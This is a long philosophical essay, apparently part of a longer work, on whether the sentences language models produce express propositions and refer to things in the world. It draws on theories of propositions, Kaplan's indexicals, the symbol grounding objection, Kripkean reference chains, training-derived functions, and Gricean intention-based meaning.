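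All this assumes that the model predicates. If it does not, it produces no instance of any of these types, however broad. Soames treats predication as basic and explains it through examples, such as seeing something as red, so his theory gives us no way to check whether a network does it. A model that cannot predicate may still print a sentence that English speakers use to perform the act, and Luis performs it himself when he reads the sentence and takes the tower to be in Paris.

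Critics object that acts are things people do, and that it makes no sense to call such things true. Soames once rejected act types for a similar reason and identified propositions with event types instead, but he no longer finds the argument persuasive. He compares a true act to an intelligent one, which we call intelligent because the person who performs it acts intelligently. Hanks points to sentences such as "Obama truly stated that Clinton is eloquent", where "truly" seems to describe an action, as "quickly" would.

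Act theorists also have an answer to the problem of truths that nobody has ever thought. Hanks holds that act types exist whether or not anyone performs them, and that they get their truth conditions from possible acts as well as actual ones. Trenton Merricks holds that propositions have no parts and represent the world by their nature. He thinks nothing further explains why they do, so it is a mistake to look for an explanation.

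### Propositions as a scale

When we say that a room has a temperature of 20 degrees, the number marks the room's place in an ordering of temperatures, but the room does not interact with the number. Paul Churchland compared belief reports to reports of this kind, and Robert Matthews later developed the comparison into a full account. On this measurement view, when we say Luis believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, we use the proposition to indicate which state he is in, much as we use 20 to indicate how warm the room is.

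On this view, two believers' states have the same content if they get the same index on the same scale. The scale has to be the same because different numbers can stand for the same temperature on different scales, as 20 °C and 68 °F do. The indexes could be sets of worlds, structures, or senses. "1 + 1 = 2" and "There is no greatest natural number" have the same index if the indexes are sets of worlds, but not if they are structures.

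A model would qualify if its states were related to one another enough like propositions are for the scale to apply. For example, the state we index with Paris should exclude the state we index with London and lead to the one we index with France. It would not matter that the states were physically unlike Ana's, since a gas and an iron bar can both be at 20 degrees.

The weak point is that no one has set out in detail which relations among beliefs the propositions are supposed to preserve, though we can do this for temperature. Without such an account, it is too easy to apply the scale to anything, as when people say the thermostat "thinks" it is cold. Defenders can point out that people used thermometers successfully long before they understood what temperature was. But those people could check one thermometer against another, and it is unclear what the equivalent check would be for a chatbot.

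### The theories compared

| Theory | Hesperus / Phosphorus | Two truths of arithmetic | English / French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of worlds | same | same | same |
| Objects and properties | same | different | same |
| Senses | different | different | same, if the words match in sense |
| Types of act | same or different, by type | different | same, unless the type includes the words used |
| Measurement | depends on the index | depends on the index | same, unless the index includes the words used |

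The fewer differences a theory recognises between contents, the easier it is for Ana and the model to share one. Sets of worlds are easy to share because they leave out how the thinker arrives at them, and Russell's structures leave out how the thinker picks out the objects. Senses and narrow act types include some of these facts, so a system that works very differently from Ana is less likely to match her. In general, contents that match on a finer standard also match on the coarser ones. If the model's sentence expresses the same Fregean thought as Ana's, it is also about the same tower and true in the same worlds, but the two sentences can be true in the same worlds without expressing the same thought.

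Some of the disagreement over whether the model's content is the same as Ana's or merely similar may therefore come from using different standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max Cresswell thinks ordinary language uses more than one, because "that" is ambiguous in reports of belief. On his view, "believes that" is sometimes sensitive only to the set of worlds and sometimes to a more finely structured meaning. This seems right for reports about chatbots. How the chatbot represents Paris hardly matters if Luis wants to know where the tower is, but sets of worlds won't help him if he wants to know whether it has understood a proof.

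### "I am in Paris"

Suppose that Ana says "I am in Paris" on the phone, and a chatbot prints the same sentence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* explains, Kaplan calls the fixed meaning of a sentence its character and distinguishes it from the content, which the character and the context determine together. A context has at least an agent, a time, a place and a possible world, and "I" refers to the agent:

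character of "I am in Paris": context → ⟨agent of the context, being in Paris⟩

When Ana speaks, the content is ⟨Ana, being in Paris⟩. The chatbot's sentence has the same character but different content, because its "I" does not refer to Ana. If the context contains no agent, that character does not yield a complete proposition. The chatbot could express Ana's content by printing "You are in Paris" to her, a sentence with a different character.

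People's judgments about who "said the same thing" do not always follow this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structured Propositions* gives the example of two people who each say "I am hungry". A listener may well judge that they said the same thing, although each spoke about himself. Cappelen and Lepore's stricter test is to report the speaker in his own words. If a chatbot outputs "I am in Paris" and Luis reports "The chatbot said that I am in Paris", he has misreported it, so "I am in Paris" depends on context. "The chatbot said that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is a correct report if the chatbot's output has any content. The test is controversial, but here it gives the same results as Kaplan's theory.

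The speaker's intentions don't affect what "I" and "tomorrow" refer to, except for the intention to use the word with its usual meaning. Many philosophers think intentions do determine what "that" and "he" refer to, which would be a problem for a system that has no intentions. Howard Wettstein argues that the reference depends instead on the cues that a competent listener would reasonably take the speaker to be relying on. Stojnić and her colleagues argue that the structure of the discourse is enough to settle the reference. In "Phil tickled Stanley. Liz poked him", "him" refers to Stanley if the second sentence describes a parallel event and to Phil if it describes the result of the first. Critics reply that something must determine the discourse's structure, and that it may well be the speaker's state of mind.

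Context may also add something to a sentence's content that no word in the sentence stands for. Mark Crimmins holds, for example, that the content of "It's raining" includes a place. If a chatbot in a data centre in Oregon prints this to a user in Lima who has asked about the weather, the place is surely Lima. Some philosophers think that "tall" depends on context as well, so that the content of "The Eiffel Tower is tall" varies with whether we are comparing it with buildings in Paris or with towers in general. Cappelen and Lepore hold instead that the sentence has the same content in every context, even if speakers usually assert something more specific. On their view, the sentence has the same content when a model produces it as when a person does, even if the comparison is different.

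### Two routes to the same worlds

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, which appeared in December 2025, applies the worlds view to chatbots. It uses category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to compare two ways in which a person can get from a question to an answer. On the human route, he consults texts that people have written and interprets them. On the model route, he writes a prompt, a trained model produces an output, and he interprets that. Each route takes his situation h to a set of propositions:

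P_human(h) = interpret(consult(h))

P_AI(h) = interpret(run(prompt(h)))

The answer is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), that is, if every proposition the person gets from the model is one he could also have got from the texts. Suppose Alice asks what the main inputs of photosynthesis are, and the texts give light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound and counts as a hallucination.

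A refusal to answer is always sound, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Answers are tested against what the texts support rather than what is true, so a falsehood that the texts support would pass. If the customer service chatbot of the payments company Klarna gives correct advice on Python programming, it fails the test, because the company's documents do not cover the subject. The framework also has the same problem with arithmetic as the worlds view. If a pupil's textbook supports 7 × 13 = 91, the answer "1 + 1 = 2" is sound too, because it expresses the same set of worlds.

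Both routes in this framework end in the same collection of propositions, but this does not show that people and models can express the same propositions, because human interpreters carry out the last step on both. P_AI(h) contains the propositions that a human interpreter ascribes to the output. If the two sets overlap, Alice can get the same propositions from the chatbot as from a library, but the output need not have expressed any proposition before she read it. The *Categorical Analysis* denies that it did, on the grounds that the model produces patterns to which people assign meaning.

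The need for an interpreter cannot justify this denial, because library books need interpreting too. The framework defines human-written text as meaningful from the start, on the grounds that human writers have seen and handled the things they write about and have to answer for their claims. These grounds have nothing to do with what readers do. In one of the framework's examples, the output "Paris", given in reply to a question about the capital of France, is only a string of five letters until someone maps it to the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. But if Ana gave the same one-word answer, her hearer would have to fill in the rest in the same way.

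An English speaker takes "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to mean what it means in English, wherever he finds it, and someone who took it to be about Lyon would have misread it. If readers could instead assign the sentence any proposition they liked, all its content would come from them, and soundness would be a fact about readers alone. The *Categorical Analysis* itself lists interpretation among the things that can go wrong, as when a brief or ambiguous output misleads its reader. It is hard to see how a reader could misread an output unless something else helped to determine its meaning. The obvious candidate is the English language, though a sceptic will say that the rules of English apply only to sentences that somebody uses, and that nobody used the sentence about the Eiffel Tower until Alice read it.

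## Whether a model's words inherit the meaning of human words

If English fixes what the model's sentence means, its word "Paris" must be connected with the city in some way. Ana learned the word from other people and has walked around the city. The model has mostly processed text, and one long-standing objection is that text alone can never connect a word with a city.

### The grounding objection

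The "symbol grounding problem," which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990, is the problem of how words connect to what they stand for. Millière and Buckner compare it to looking up a word in a Chinese dictionary without knowing any Chinese. The reader finds more Chinese words, and looking those up will never get him from the words to what they stand for.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the objection to language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and then cuts the cable and replies to one islander in the other's place. It copes well with small talk, but when the islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what she can do with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because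 it does not know what bears and sticks are.

The argument behind the story goes roughly like this:

1. A language model learns only from linguistic form, such as written characters.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. No system can learn that relation from form alone.
4. So a language model does not learn what words mean.
5. A system that has not learned what words mean cannot produce meaningful text with them.
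6. So the text that a language model produces is meaningless.

The second premise follows Bender and Koller's definitions, which Rhee (2026) summarises in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. They define form as any observable realisation of language, and meaning as the relation between form and something external to language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

The first premise is true of the octopus but less clearly true of current models, since many of them also train on images, and developers tune them on people's ratings. Grindrod thinks the third premise is too hasty, because statistical analysis often recovers variables that nobody recorded in the data. In 2013, for example, researchers found that in a network trained on plain text, the distance and direction from "man" to "woman" were roughly the same as from "king" to "queen", although nothing in the data labelled any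 word as masculine or feminine. A sceptic can accept this and reply that it concerns only how words relate to each other. A system could register that no king is a queen even if its word "queen" had no connection to any actual queen.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, points out that he can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing it means that the dog barks. He may even say something true by doing so. The octopus's failure with the bear is a good reason to deny that it understands the word "bear", but it doesn't follow that the word is meaningless in its messages.

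### Chains of use

Kripke argued that a name refers to its bearer through its history. Somebody names a child or a city, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. Later speakers can use the name to refer to the bearer even if they know little about it or have false beliefs about it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* cites two of his examples. Someone can refer to Cicero while knowing only that he was a Roman orator, a description that fits many people. And someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein, though the belief is false.

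Hilary Putnam argued for a similar view about words for kinds of stuff. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and seas is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before the rise of chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about the local liquid. But her word "water" would still have referred to H₂O and her counterpart's to XYZ, so what goes on inside a speaker does not determine what her words refer to. Putnam also described a "division of linguistic labour". He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell them apart.

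Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied these ideas to language models in 2024. In reply to the grounding objection, they argued that a model's inputs are not bare strings of symbols, because each string has a history that connects it with things in the world. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, discusses their example of a man who has read a single article, consisting only of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, since Gödel proved this, and it is the man's only information about Peano, but he is still talking about Peano when he repeats it. If one false sentence is enough for a person to refer to Peano, a model that has processed a vast number of sentences about Paris seems no worse placed to refer to Paris. Mandelkern and Linzen stop short of a definite yes and make the answer depend on whether models "belong to our speech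 community", as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) report in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*

If the model does inherit reference in this way, its "Paris" refers to the same city as Ana's, and its "Eiffel Tower" to the same tower, even if its information about Paris is very different from hers. Similarly, the man whose only belief about Peano is false refers to the same person as a historian of mathematics does. Shared reference would be enough for the two sentences to express the same proposition on the worlds view and on Russell's, but not for them to express the same Fregean thought.

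Ostertag objects that history alone can't determine what a word refers to. An externalist can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ by pointing out that H₂O played a part in the history of our word and XYZ did not. But this doesn't explain why it refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen has also been present wherever people have used the word in the presence of water. Saying that ordinary speakers defer to chemists doesn't help, because chemists use the word in different ways. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a flask means something less pure than one who is running an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes, so we would still have to explain which of these uses everyone else defers to.

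This is a serious objection to the view that history alone determines what a word refers to, but it applies to human speakers as much as to models. Something must have made "water" a word for H₂O rather than oxygen, perhaps what early speakers were disposed to count as more of the same stuff. A child who learns the word today doesn't have to settle its reference again, and neither does a model if it can borrow the word as the child does. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if the model had the right intentions, or if such intentions were unnecessary, but he doubts that either condition holds.

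### What keeps a chain intact

Kripke held that a causal connection passes on a name's reference only if the person who learns the name intends to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Without this condition, it would be hard to explain how a chain of reference can end. If a man names his dog after Fidel Castro, his use of "Castro" for the dog is causally connected with the Cuban leader, but he isn't referring to the leader, because he doesn't intend to use the name with its old reference.

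Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of this intention. In his view, some mechanism must ensure continuity between past and future uses of a name, and in people that mechanism is usually an intention. Engineers build models to pick up words from text and use them as they are used there, and Koch thinks this ensures the same continuity without any intention on the model's part.

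Green doubts Koch's claim that models use words in "just the same way" as the texts they learn from. Models represent words as lists of numbers based on how the words are distributed, and people may well not. A person who writes that a beach ball is red may be looking at it, which a model trained on text cannot do. But Koch's argument seems to require only that the model preserve a word's reference, even if it learns and uses the word differently from people. Green also considers the weaker claim that models use words in "largely the same way", but he doesn't show that it fails.

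*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives another argument against Koch. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books uses the books as data, and it makes no difference that their sentences express propositions. The paper argues that text is used in the same way in training, so models never join the chains of communication that run through it. The comparison is not very convincing, because a count of "and" does not depend on what the books are about, whereas a model that has learned from text about Paris can answer questions about Paris. The paper also relies on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, while conceding that this account does not come from introspection.

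The essay nevertheless concludes that the outputs can be true or false, because the designers intended to build something that answers questions with true sentences. In a similar case, a father and son both called Samuel share an email account, and their bank's computer sends a message that begins "Message for SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but the name refers to one of them because of the form he filled in and the bank's general purposes. Likewise, a thermostat that displays "70.3 F" displays a truth if it is working as its makers intended.

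Jessica Pepp and Emma Borg think Koch did not need a substitute for intention. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp defends an "austere" account on which a speaker can borrow reference by mechanical repetition. She appeals to involuntary uses of names and to the way children use words. A man who mutters his sister's name in his sleep surely utters her name and not just a sound like it, but it is hard to credit him with an intention about how to use it. Borg argues that a model's English sentences can have their standard content through deference to the linguistic community, even if the model lacks agency or conscious understanding.

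Green reaches a similar conclusion through J. L. Austin's distinction between levels of speech act. A phatic act only requires speakers to be sensitive to the grammar of the words they produce, as Green is when he utters the Swahili sentence and recognises which word is the verb. A locutionary act also requires knowing what the sentence means, and an illocutionary act, such as a claim or a warning, requires committing oneself to its content. Green thinks that models perform at least phatic acts, since there is good evidence that they are sensitive to grammar. He also thinks that words used in such acts keep their ordinary meaning. His argument, unlike Koch's, covers words such as "not" and "every", which nobody introduced by pointing at something and naming it.

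Grindrod adapts two older theories of language. The first comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers of the name "Paris" deal with the city directly, and can recognise it and add to what the community knows about it. Consumers have only picked up some of this information, but they still use the name in the full sense. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod thinks a model is a consumer of every name it uses. He cites evidence that models have stored the relevant information. For example, even early models were fairly good at identifying that in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", "Barbara" stands for a person, "the UK" for a place and "the NHS" for an organisation. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a naming practice, mainly to settle which bearer of a shared name they meant. Grindrod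 drops this requirement and suggests that other facts could settle this, including what people say after the name appears.

The second theory is Ruth Millikan's, on which people keep reproducing a word or a grammatical form because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for instance, survive because they tend to give hearers true beliefs. An utterance gets its meaning from belonging to a lineage of such reproduced uses, whatever the speaker has in mind. On Grindrod's reading, a model's output belongs to the lineage if the word's function helps to explain why the model produced it. He thinks the function does help to explain this, because a network must pick up on what people use a word for in order to predict where they will use it. A program that chooses each word based only on the previous word would not meet this condition.

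Grindrod warns against trying one theory after another until one implies that models' words have meaning. Several of these accounts were proposed as answers to the question about models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The human cases are better evidence. The sleeper, the child and the man who has read about Peano all suggest that a word can keep its reference without a new intention from each person who produces it, even if people first needed intentions to give the word a meaning.

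### Libraries and new names

Lederman and Mahowald examine the idea that models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They call this view bibliotechnism. It implies that a model's text has only derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her sentence has basic meaning, and every printed copy has derivative meaning because it is causally connected to what she wrote. Even if a page blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet.

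Models, however, produce sentences that no one has written before, and inheriting the meanings of individual words is not enough to make those sentences meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald describe a program that copies words one at a time, at random, from its training data. Each word would keep its meaning, but if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence as a whole would be meaningless, like one formed by wind in sand. It would lack what they call the "glue" that binds words together. By contrast, a program that takes a sentence from its data and replaces the name with another might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

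Grammar alone does not make a model's new sentences meaningful, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility instead, meaning that someone could understand the string according to the conventions of English. They argue that if a model reliably produces intelligible text because its training text was intelligible, its new sentences can inherit meaning, as its words do. Photocopying is therefore a better comparison for the model's words than for its sentences.

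New names are harder to explain by inheritance. Suppose a chatbot draws a cat out of keyboard characters, calls the cat's crooked tail "the Flick", and says in its next reply that it has made the Flick longer. The name seems to refer to the tail, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training data, since the tail didn't exist when people wrote those texts. If a person had made the drawing, we would say she intended to call the tail "the Flick".

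Lederman and Mahowald point out that the problem disappears if models have intentions. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if crediting it with them best explains its behaviour, so on their view models might have intentions. Pepp suggests that a simpler capacity to "have in mind" a particular object would be enough, and that this might come from how a model processes its inputs and its own earlier text. A bibliotechnist could also say that the user does the naming when she takes up the word and asks for a shorter Flick. That seems right for later uses, but it implies that "the Flick" referred to nothing when the chatbot first used it. The problem does not affect the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, because that sentence contains no new names.

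### Meaning from role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the assumption that reference matters most to meaning, because "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent. In their view, such terms get their meaning from their connections with other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is connected with "machine", "energy" and "impossible", and someone who grasps these connections grasps the concept. Since people's writing reflects such connections, a model could learn them from text, and its word "Paris" would then have content through its connections with "France", "capital" and "Seine".

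The main difficulty is that roles may not fix truth conditions. Before chemistry, "water" played the same role on Earth as on Twin Earth, since people on both planets inferred that what they called water was drinkable, fell as rain and froze in winter. If Putnam is right, the word still had different referents, so something besides its role must have determined them. Adding more words does not help, because their roles would also match on the two planets. On this view, the role of "Paris" does not determine whether it refers to our Paris or to a perfect replica on Twin Earth.

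Millière and Buckner mention further problems. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed the theory, asked whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to determine it. His version also included links to the senses and to action, which a text-only model does not straightforwardly have. Inferring "Ana is in France" from "Ana is in Paris" also means treating the second as a reason for the first, which may take more than a strong statistical association between the words. And if every connection counts towards meaning, it may follow that no two thinkers share any meaning.

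Rhee combines role with inheritance. He agrees that chains of use can connect a model's words with things, but thinks this leaves out how the model uses that connection. He suggests that people refer using a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and habits of correction that together pick out a thing. A person's profile for the Golden Gate Bridge might include how it looks, where it is and what people say about it. People's writing contains traces of their profiles, and training turns these traces into numerical relations spread over many weights. The model can then activate the profile for Paris in France or Paris in Texas, depending on the context.

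This account plausibly explains how a model distinguishes its two Parises, and Rhee claims only that models may have a derivative form of reference, without human understanding. The account is less convincing as a theory of what reference is. The man who has read one false sentence about Peano has almost no profile, and the little he has fits Gödel better. If he still refers to Peano, profiles explain how well someone can use a name more than they explain whom the name refers to.

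### Acquiring the function of tracking the world

The accounts based on inheritance concern words on a screen. They don't settle whether anything inside the model is about Paris. Many philosophers who want to explain mental content in natural terms start by requiring that an internal state carry information about the thing it represents and that the system use that information. They usually add that carrying the information must be the state's function, because otherwise the state could never be wrong. For example, a frog snaps at a speck of dirt because the speck puts its brain into the state that flies usually cause. That is a mistake only if the state's function is to indicate flies rather than to respond to anything small and dark.

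Patrick Butlin applied this approach to language models in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021). Functions come from a history of selection, which for a model means training, and pretraining selects whatever helps to predict the next text token. Because this task is about relations between words, Butlin doubted that it could give a model's states the function of tracking anything outside language, though Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified his position. Grindrod also argues that success at prediction can't be what connects a model's states with the world, because a network trained on an elaborate artificial language whose expressions stood for nothing would presumably learn to predict that language very well too.

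Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that models are trained to do more than predict text. Fine-tuning on people's judgments favours internal states that help a model give accurate answers. Suppose that raters mark down "The Eiffel Tower is in London" because it is false. A state that distinguishes Paris from London then survives training partly because it helps the model get a fact about the world right, so it may acquire the function of carrying information about that fact. The state's causal link to Paris runs through text, as does our own link to Aristotle. On this account, reference depends on the right learning history, and having a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient.

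They mention two other possible sources of such functions. An example in a prompt may set a standard of correctness beyond predicting the next token, and a model may learn the rules of a game, such as noughts and crosses, from enough records of play.

Grindrod is not persuaded, because models could already write impressive text before developers fine-tuned them on ratings, and it would be odd if a comparatively small extra stage made the difference between having content and having none. But a short period of selection could give a state a function without making the model much more capable. A worry that seems more serious is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so training may favour states that track what raters will accept. When raters are competent and check their facts, what they accept coincides with what is true, just as the small dark specks a frog sees are mostly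 flies. If the two often differ, as they may on difficult subjects, it is unclear which of them the states have the function of tracking.

The words on the screen can have inherited their reference from human words even if Mollo and Millière's argument fails. If the argument succeeds, the model also has states of its own that can be right or wrong about where the tower is. It would need such states to have beliefs about the tower.

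### Three hard cases

Suppose engineers train a model on equal amounts of text from Earth and Twin Earth, all written before anyone knew chemistry and with no labels to show which planet it came from. What does the model's "water" refer to? Green considers a similar case in which "Aristotle" names the philosopher in some training texts and the shipping magnate Onassis in others. He thinks the model's "Aristotle" is ambiguous. A mention of the four causes or of Jackie Onassis may indicate which man an output is about, and if nothing does, there may be no fact about which one it means.

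Context helps less with "water", because people on both planets write the same things about it. Half of the word's history leads to H₂O and half to XYZ. The model's word may refer to neither in particular, or it may cover both liquids, as "jade" covers two different minerals. Either way, its content does not exactly match that of "water" on Earth, even if the model prints the same sentences that people on Earth write. On a pure conceptual-role theory, however, this mixed history does not affect the word's content, because the word has the same role on both planets. The conversation may also affect what the word refers to. If a user on Earth asks whether there is water in her cellar, and the model takes the word from her question, its reply is connected to H₂O through her use of the word and not only through the training data.

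Suppose a chatbot prints "Moreau and Whitlock (2017) found in *The Silent Beak* that parrots understand negation", but no such authors or paper exist. "Parrots" and "negation" have inherited their usual meanings, but no chain leads from the title to a paper, and in Evans's terms there are no producers for the chatbot to depend on. If the title works purely as a name, it has no paper to refer to, so on Russell's theory the sentence may not express a complete proposition.

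Yet a user who checks the reference will say that it is false, and she seems to be right. This is probably because a citation also works as a description. It conveys that there is a paper from 2017 with that title and those authors, and every word needed to say this has its ordinary meaning. The same would be true if a dishonest student had made up the reference. If the chatbot instead credited Kripke with a paper he never wrote, the output would refer to Kripke and say something false about him. Invented citations therefore don't show that a model's words generally fail to refer. They differ from "the Flick", where the object exists and only the name is new.

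**A model with no history.** Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman walks and talks like Davidson, but Davidson held that it means nothing by the sounds it makes, because it has never learned any words. Similarly, a fault could fill a disk with random numbers that happen to match a trained model's weights exactly. A model run from that disk would answer every question just as the trained model does.

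If reference depends on chains of use, lineages or a history of selection, the accidental model's "Paris" does not refer to Paris. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts this result and holds that such a model would not be providing truths. If content depends only on conceptual role, or on how best to explain behaviour, the accidental model has whatever content the trained one has. Green's test is harder to apply. He denies that dust that settles in the shape of a sentence contains any words, because grammar did not help produce the shape. The accidental model's outputs depend on grammatical structure, but the grammar matches that of English only by luck.

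The historical verdict has an awkward consequence when the accidental model talks to someone. If a user asks, "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris?", her words have a history, and the model could pick them up from her. Its reply "Yes, the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" might then refer to the tower and the city, but if its next sentence mentioned "France", that word would refer to nothing. Some people will take this as a reason to doubt that history matters so much, while others will say that our intuitions about such an unlikely coincidence are weak evidence. No actual model is in this position. When a company copies a trained model's weights to a second data centre, the copy comes from the original, so its words have the same history.

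### Narrow content

Someone who is unsure about all these histories might appeal instead to narrow content, which a state has purely because of what is inside the thinker. Wide content also depends on the thinker's surroundings, as in Putnam's argument. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from the internalist side of this debate.

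Jerry Fodor once proposed that narrow content is a rule which takes a thinker's surroundings and yields a wide content:

narrow content of "water": surroundings → the liquid that the thinker's thoughts are about there

The rule assigns H₂O to "water" on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. It resembles Kaplan's character, which for the word "I" gives Ana when she says it and Luis when he does. Speakers on the two planets share the rule even though they refer to different liquids, and the accidental model and the trained one share it too.

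Narrow content has two drawbacks as content for Ana and the model to share. It is a rule that is not true or false until we add some surroundings, so no one could learn where the tower is from narrow content alone. It also depends entirely on what is inside the thinker, which is where Ana and the model differ most. Her "Paris" is connected with remembered streets and her route to work, and the model's with patterns from text. Their rules might agree on a coarse description, such as "the city people call 'Paris', with the famous iron tower", but we would have to decide how much of the rest to ignore. Narrow content is therefore easy for two copies of a model to share and much harder for a model to share with a person, whereas inherited reference could be the same for Ana and the model despite their differences.

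## Whether content needs an intention or an act of assertion

If names pass from speaker to speaker, a model's "Paris" may refer to the city even though the model intends nothing by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree, arguing that an utterance has a literal meaning only if it is produced with certain intentions, which language models cannot have. They conclude that what models print has no literal meaning. Their argument draws on a tradition that goes back to a 1957 paper by the philosopher Paul Grice.

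### Speaker meaning

Grice started from what a person means on a particular occasion, which philosophers call speaker meaning. Suppose that Ana tells her group, "The tower is closed." On Grice's analysis, she means that the tower is closed if she intends

1. her listeners to believe that the tower is closed,
2. her listeners to recognise that she intends this, and
3. their recognition to be part of their reason for believing it.

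The second condition rules out hidden influence. In one of Grice's examples, someone leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect that man. The person who leaves the handkerchief doesn't mean anything by it, since the plan works only if the detective misses the intention. The third condition rules out cases in which the evidence alone is enough to produce the belief. If Ana leads her group to the locked gate, they can see that the tower is closed whatever they think she intends.

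What a speaker means can differ from what her sentence means. If Ana says "Lovely weather" in a hailstorm, she means that the weather is awful, but the sentence doesn't. Grice hoped to explain sentence meaning through speaker meaning. Roughly, "The tower is closed" means what it does because English speakers have regularly used it to mean that. Someone could accept this and still think that each new instance of the sentence has its usual meaning, whatever produces it, because past speakers' intentions already settled that meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need the stronger claim that an instance has its meaning only if whoever produces it has intentions too.

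### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. A speaker, Sita, says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see it is a cricket bat. They think most people would judge that she has said something false, even though her listeners could interpret her sentence as true. So her intention helps determine what "bat" means. They make the same point about "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall. The sentence is true if the speaker means tall for a boy of his age.

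They then extend the claim to unambiguous words. Any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and they think something about the speaker must connect it with the conventions of one of them. The speaker's intention is necessary for this but not sufficient, since nobody can make a word mean whatever he likes.

This may seem to ask too much of a small child, who speaks well but has never thought about conventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the intentions can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak, that connection is her implicit intention.

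Their second premise is that models lack even implicit intentions, for which they give several reasons:

- Text tokens often don't match units of meaning, and each has a single numerical code, so "bat" has the same code for both kinds of bat.
- The same kind of network can learn from images, proteins or brain scans, and they see no way for it to register that its numbers stand for words.
- Training rewards the prediction of text tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict them.
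- When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls the trains and chooses words to express what she remembers. A model samples one text token at a time from candidates that need not share a meaning, and it may give inconsistent answers on different occasions.

The first reason applies only at the start of the calculation, before the surrounding text has changed the numbers for "bat". Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates two uses of "racket", because one helps predict "tennis" and "serve" and the other helps predict "din" and "banging". They cite experiments that found fine-grained differences in word sense in models' activations.

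A network's ability to handle many kinds of data is not much evidence against content either, since nerve cells also carry signals about sounds, smells and words. What training rewards doesn't settle what a network has learned to do. Inconsistent answers are a better reason for doubt, because they suggest that there is no stable thought behind some outputs. But this doubt doesn't apply to an answer about the tower that a model gives consistently across many wordings.

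Stone and Stojnić also doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, for reasons that concern full Gricean intentions. Besides arguing that training need not favour any particular proposition, they note that on a common theory of intention, someone who intends to do something has committed to it and stops considering alternatives. It is not clear that a chatbot does this. Grice's conditions require still more, because the chatbot would have to aim to change the user's beliefs through her recognition of this aim.

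It is fairly plausible that chatbots lack intentions this demanding, but much less plausible that every meaningful use of a word requires them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore turn to implicit intentions. This weaker requirement makes their second premise harder to defend, because they have to show that nothing in a network plays the role of Sita's two concepts for "bat".

### Their replies and ersatz meaning

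An externalist might say that models don't need intentions because they can defer to the linguistic community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that someone can refer to Peano after reading one false sentence about him, but they think the reader must still have, at least implicitly, the intention that Kripke required. In their view, the reader acquires a concept of Peano from the sentence, and this concept explains the reader's later uses of the name. They think models have no such concepts.

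They also consider a proposal from *Making AI Intelligible* that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system has stored under that name. They object that a model has a single code for "Muhammad", a name that millions of people share. If a famous boxer were the main source, the model would refer to the boxer even when it told another Muhammad his credit score. This objection also overlooks the effect of context on activations. They make a better, more general point that a causal source is not enough for reference, because every effect has causes but most effects don't represent anything.

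On a conceptual-role theory, a model might mean *and* by "and" if it moves from "A and B" to "A" and to "B", and from "A" and "B" together to "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of true and false. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already have propositional content.

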